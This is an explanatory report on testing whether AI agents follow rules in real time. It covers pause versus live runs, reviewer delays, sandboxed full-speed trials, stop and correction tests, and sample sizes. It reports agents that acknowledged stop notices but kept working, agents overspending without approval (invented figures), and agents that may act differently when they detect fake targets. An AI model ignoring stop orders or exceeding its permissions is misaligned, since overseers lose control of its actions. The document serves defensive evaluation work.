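Evaluators can measure how far results from tests with pauses or approval steps hold in real time by running the same tasks with and without each pause, and by timing the people who would have to step in. Nobody appears to have published a test that does all of this to measure whether agents follow rules, though researchers have tried several of the parts, mostly in tests of skill.

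| Step | What evaluators do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide in advance which actions count as violations and what counts as the first sign of harm | Common for violations, a proposal for the first sign |
| 2 | Run the same tasks with the world paused or live, and with no reviewer or with step approval | Only in part. Studies have varied the clock or the reviewer, but apparently not both |
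| 3 | Repeat the live runs at several clock speeds | Yes for skill, but not for rule-keeping |
| 4 | Let the agent run at full speed among harmless stand-ins, and review the records afterwards | Yes in hacking tests. The more controlled version described below is a proposal |
| 5 | Time how quickly people stop planted violations during a normal workload | A proposal |
| 6 | Interrupt the agent and measure how long it continues and what state it leaves | Small studies have measured stopping, but not the state left behind |

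### Four versions of the same task

Each task runs in both a paused and a live world, with and without a reviewer. The figures below are invented and show the share of runs in which the ticket-buying agent spends more than $100 without asking.

| | No reviewer | Step approval |
|---|---|---|
| **World paused** | 6% | 1% |
| **World live** | 14% | 5% |

Without a reviewer, the agent overspends in 6% of runs when the world is paused and 14% when it is live. Step approval prevents five out of six violations in the paused world but only about two-thirds in the live one, perhaps because some approvals are out of date by the time the payment goes through. An evaluator who ran only the version with both pauses would report a rate of 1% and miss the 14% rate in live runs without a reviewer.

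In the live runs with approval, the ticket site has to keep selling while the reviewer decides. If sales stop, the test includes a pause, and a slow review has no effect on which tickets are left.

All four versions should have the same starting state, the same instructions and the same random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as when a seat sells out. Keeping the instructions the same can be hard. Xu and colleagues, for example, warned agents in the running city that the world would keep moving. An extra set of paused runs with the live instructions would separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the warning.

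Evaluators can also assign review at random. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), the researchers froze each turn in which an agent was about to use a tool on a simulated phone, then randomly chose whether an AI reviewer would judge it. They collected 3,096 runs per agent. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the effect of reviewing a single turn, but every agent worked under a mixture of reviewed and unreviewed turns. A test of rule-keeping should assign review to whole runs, since an early veto can change what the agent does later.

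The clock sweep shows at what speed conduct changes. Evaluators might run the simulated world at a quarter, half, one, two and four times its expected speed. If violations jump from 2% at half speed to 12% at normal speed, evaluators can test speeds in between. Doubling the world's speed has the same effect on an agent as doubling its response time, so a sweep without a reviewer also gives some idea of how the agent would behave on a slow server.

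### Running at full speed without real victims

When an agent runs at full speed, nobody may be able to stop it in time, so the test environment has to be one where its actions can't do harm. Raftari proposes a testbed with simulated company services, invented identities, decoy websites and no route to any public system. The testbed would keep its controls and logs on separate machines that the agent can't reach.

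The proposal includes two kinds of trial. In one, the network is sealed but contains planted weaknesses, and the agent can break the rules only by exploiting them. In the other, the agent reads in its instructions that it is offline, but it can reach a decoy network. The right response is to notice the contradiction, stop and tell someone. Evaluators would also vary whether the task has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for forbidden routes.

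Reviewers can then read the records without time pressure, but they need to know that the records are complete. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions but left out the session that contained a fourth incident. Comparing the list of launched runs with the list of transcripts would catch such gaps. Evaluators can also plant known violations in the records and count how many the reviewers find.

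Since an agent may behave differently if it recognises the targets as fake, evaluators should also record any suspicion it expresses.

### What should evaluators record?

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Proposed violations | Count each distinct forbidden action the agent tries, and note whether it could have succeeded |
| Executed violations | Count those that take effect |
| Action age | Subtract the time of the observation from the time the action takes effect |
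| Time from first sign to harm | Start at the first visible warning and end when nobody can prevent the harm any longer |
| Time to notice | Start at the suspect act and end when a person acknowledges the problem |
| Time to understand and decide | Start at the acknowledgement and end when the person orders a stop |
| Time to stop | Start at the order and end when the agent's last action has taken effect |
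| Actions during the delay | List everything the agent does between the suspect act and the stop |

Someone may acknowledge an alert within five seconds but need ten minutes to understand it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates the time to acknowledgement from the time to "competent control". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends separate reporting for alerts that AI systems resolve without human review. If evaluators combined these with the alerts that people review, thousands of quick automatic decisions could hide a few that waited hours for a person.

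The first sign of harm is the hardest entry to record fairly. Someone who reads the log afterwards knows how the run ended, and may see a warning that nobody could have recognised at the time. Two people who don't know the outcome should mark the first sign independently, using only what a supervisor would have seen.

### Is there time to stop the agent?

Raftari recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time that the alert and the stop take under a realistic workload, including several runs at once. The comparison could work like this:

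1. Evaluators let the agent run at full speed in the isolated environment and list the time from first sign to harm in every harmful run.
2. They plant similar violations in a reviewer's normal workload, block them from taking effect, and time the response from first sign to stop.
3. They compare the fastest harm with the slowest stop.
4. If the stop could come too late, they require the software to hold that kind of action before it takes effect.

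*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision. This is too lenient, because half of all reviews take longer than the median. Suppose the fastest harm in 100 harmful runs takes 90 seconds, and in 50 drills the median stop takes 40 seconds and the slowest takes four minutes. The median is under 90 seconds, but at least one stop would have come too late to prevent the fastest harm.

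The fastest harm in the test is also unlikely to be the fastest possible. If later runs resemble the tested ones, the chance that the next harmful run beats all $n$ earlier ones is

$$\frac{1}{n+1} .$$

After observing 100 harmful runs, evaluators should expect about 1% of later harmful runs, or about ten in the next 1,000, to be faster than any they saw. A newer model may be faster still.

The workload matters because alerts queue. Suppose alerts arrive at random and a review takes 30 seconds on average, with an exponential distribution. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average time from alert to decision is

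$$T = \frac{30}{1-\rho}\ \text{seconds} .$$

A reviewer who is busy half the time takes one minute on average to clear an alert, but one who is busy 90% of the time takes five. Each review is as quick as before and the reviewer is still keeping up, but alerts wait longer for attention. A drill in a quiet hour would miss this delay, as well as the surges that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns about, when one incident sets off many alarms together.

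A heavy workload can also reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests establishing the right answers with enough time and resources, then checking what reviewers catch under the workload they will have in use. The difference is a direct estimate of how much a test with unlimited review time overstates what they will catch.

Some stops fail for reasons other than speed, and drills can include these failures too. Perez describes a person at the scene who has no permission to stop the system, and a pilot who continues an unstable landing approach despite being required to abandon it. Another example is an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. Evaluators may find it hard to decide when to start timing such a run.

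Evaluators who can't time every kind of harm should start with serious, irreversible ones. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists transferring money, deleting data and sending messages among irreversible actions.

### How quickly can software respond?

Automatic responses are easier to time than people's. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that checks for harm after each step an agent completes. Under one rule, for example, the system might check whenever the agent runs code whether it has copied a sensitive file to an unprotected folder and, if so, instruct it to delete the copy. The system then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

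| Type of agent | Agent's own work | Check | Response | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Acts in a simulated home | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Uses a web browser | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

The check and response together took 17 to 38 seconds, far less than the days people needed in several of the 2026 incidents. AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents with the coding agent, all 143 in the simulated home and 44 of 47 in the browser. The developers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in each test, so these rates may not apply to harms nobody anticipated.

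The check starts only after a step has finished, which is too late to prevent some harms. When the coding agent posted sensitive files online, AIR detected the leak in all 25 runs but could not undo it.

The agent also carries out the check itself, so its work on the task pauses for this automatic review, while events around it may continue. On safe tasks, AIR increased the total time from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds in the simulated home and from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds in the browser. A live test should include that delay. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster checking model alongside the agent, with a short delay between steps.

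### What happens when someone interrupts the agent?

A stop button works only if the agent, or the software that runs it, responds. Evaluators can test this by sending a stop command or a correction during a run, then recording when the message arrives, what the agent does afterwards and what it leaves unfinished.

Even an obedient agent may not receive a stop message immediately. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that passes on a user's message before the model's next step, without halting the tool call in progress. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes a queued message, which the agent reads once its running tool calls finish, from an interruption, which discards the rest of the turn. If a command takes ten minutes, a queued "stop" could wait almost that long, so the test should include some slow commands.

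#### Telling an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's health and sent a stop notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. After the notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task.

In half of those runs, the notice appeared in the output of a command, and neither model mentioned it. Not responding may partly be good security practice, since attackers also hide instructions in tool output. But in the other half, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time and still finished the task.

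Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in the command output, so the result depends heavily on the model. All three models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

The most reliable method didn't depend on the model's cooperation. On another task, Munirathinam added a program that ended the run as soon as a stop notice appeared in a tool's output. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, which stopped by themselves in only 23% of comparable runs. But the program acts after a tool returns its result, so it wouldn't stop a harmful command already in progress.

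The server check only read information, so these runs couldn't show what damage a badly timed stop might do. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new system and deletes each original before saving the copy. An immediate stop could lose a record, while a stop one second later would leave every record in one system or the other. Munirathinam's proposed standard allows an agent to take the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. Evaluators should therefore judge the final state as well as the number of extra actions. The raters in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly compared what each agent had put right, and considered speed only when the outcomes were equal.

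#### Correcting an agent

A correction is harder to follow than a stop, because the agent has to change course and keep working. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) corrected six models during 165 web tasks. By default, the correction came 60% of the way through the agent's original run. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within 30. Mistral Large 3 completed 23% within 30.

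A test that counts only actions can miss a delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost the same number of actions with the added requirement as without it, but wrote about 1,700 more tokens. At 64 tokens per second, that is 27 seconds of extra thinking. The success rates also don't show how many actions the model took under the old instruction after the new one arrived. That number matters more if the old instruction was harmful.

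#### Interrupting the reasoning itself

An agent may spend minutes thinking before it acts, so a person might want to interrupt it then. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, did this with models solving mathematics and coding problems:

- When the researchers ended the reasoning early, models often continued it in the answer. Some answers became up to ten times longer, and in coding tasks the reasoning moved into comments in the code.
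- When told to hurry, models sometimes gave up reasoning almost immediately. Accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%.
- When new information arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. About 80% of the errors in an analysis of earlier interruptions came from models doubting or ignoring the update.

Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that the model had verified the update, solved this last problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions. An attacker might use the same sentence to make a false update convincing. An alignment test should therefore include corrections from people who have no authority over the agent, and count obeying them as a failure.

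These models only answered questions, so the study doesn't show how an interrupted agent would use its tools. Wu and colleagues also couldn't run the test properly on commercial models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders insert text during the reasoning. To interrupt those models, independent evaluators may have to wait for the next step or cut the connection.

### How many runs does a test need?

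A clean record in 100 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent commits no violation in $n$ independent runs, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If an agent never overspends in 100 runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of overspending is about 3%. An agent that overspends in 3% of runs would still complete 100 runs without a violation about one time in 20. Munirathinam gives a limit of 3.6% for the same result, using a two-sided confidence interval. Pan and colleagues used ten test tasks per type of game, and with only ten clean runs the limit would be 26%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

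Comparing two conditions takes more runs than many people expect. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of paused runs and 6% of live ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, evaluators need

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 376$$

runs in each condition, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. Four conditions would take 1,504 runs. Checking whether the reviewer prevents fewer violations in the live world than in the paused one takes about twice as many, if the difference to detect is again four percentage points and the rates are similar.

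The formulas also assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $r$ is the correlation between them, each run is worth only

$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)r}$$

of an independent one. With ten runs of each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.2, 100 runs provide about as much information as 36. A clean record would then still allow a rate of about 8%. It is usually better to add tasks than to repeat the same ones, although running identical tasks in every condition helps with the comparison.

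### Can simulated reviewers keep the cost down?

The model may be the cheapest part of the test. Pan and colleagues paid about 51 cents per game for GPT-6.1-sol, so 1,504 similar runs would cost about $770, though longer tasks would cost more. Half of those runs need a reviewer. At 200 steps per run and 33 seconds per decision, reviewing them would take almost 1,400 hours, or about 34 full-time weeks.

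Shortening runs to ten steps would cut the reviewing to 69 hours, and that length might be realistic for many products. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

A simulated reviewer would make longer runs practical. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes one in which fixed rules determine whether a request is approved, declined or postponed, and a language model only writes the reply. Requests sent while the simulated person is asleep receive no decision. To use such a reviewer in a test of oversight, evaluators would have to add delays and mistakes based on measurements of real people.

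A simulated reviewer should reproduce the spread of a real person's delays as well as the average. Suppose half of a person's decisions take six seconds and the other half take 60. A simulated reviewer that always took the average of 33 seconds would always act within a 40-second window, while the real person would miss it half the time. The simulation should draw each delay together with its verdict, since hurried decisions may contain more mistakes. It should also use measurements from the end of a shift as well as the beginning. Some runs with real reviewers would still be necessary to check that the simulated ones give similar results.

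A token clock also reduces variation caused by server speed, so evaluators can repeat a run months later, or on different hardware, under the same timing rules. The agent's actions may still differ, because it may write something different when the run is repeated.

But a token clock leaves out real serving delays, which can matter most when many people are using the service. Tang and colleagues also couldn't use their token clock for models that choose actions without writing text, because those models don't report token counts. Evaluators could use the token clock for most of the clock sweep, then repeat some runs in ordinary time during both quiet and busy hours. They could also record real serving delays and add them to the token clock, which would make the delays of a busy hour repeatable.
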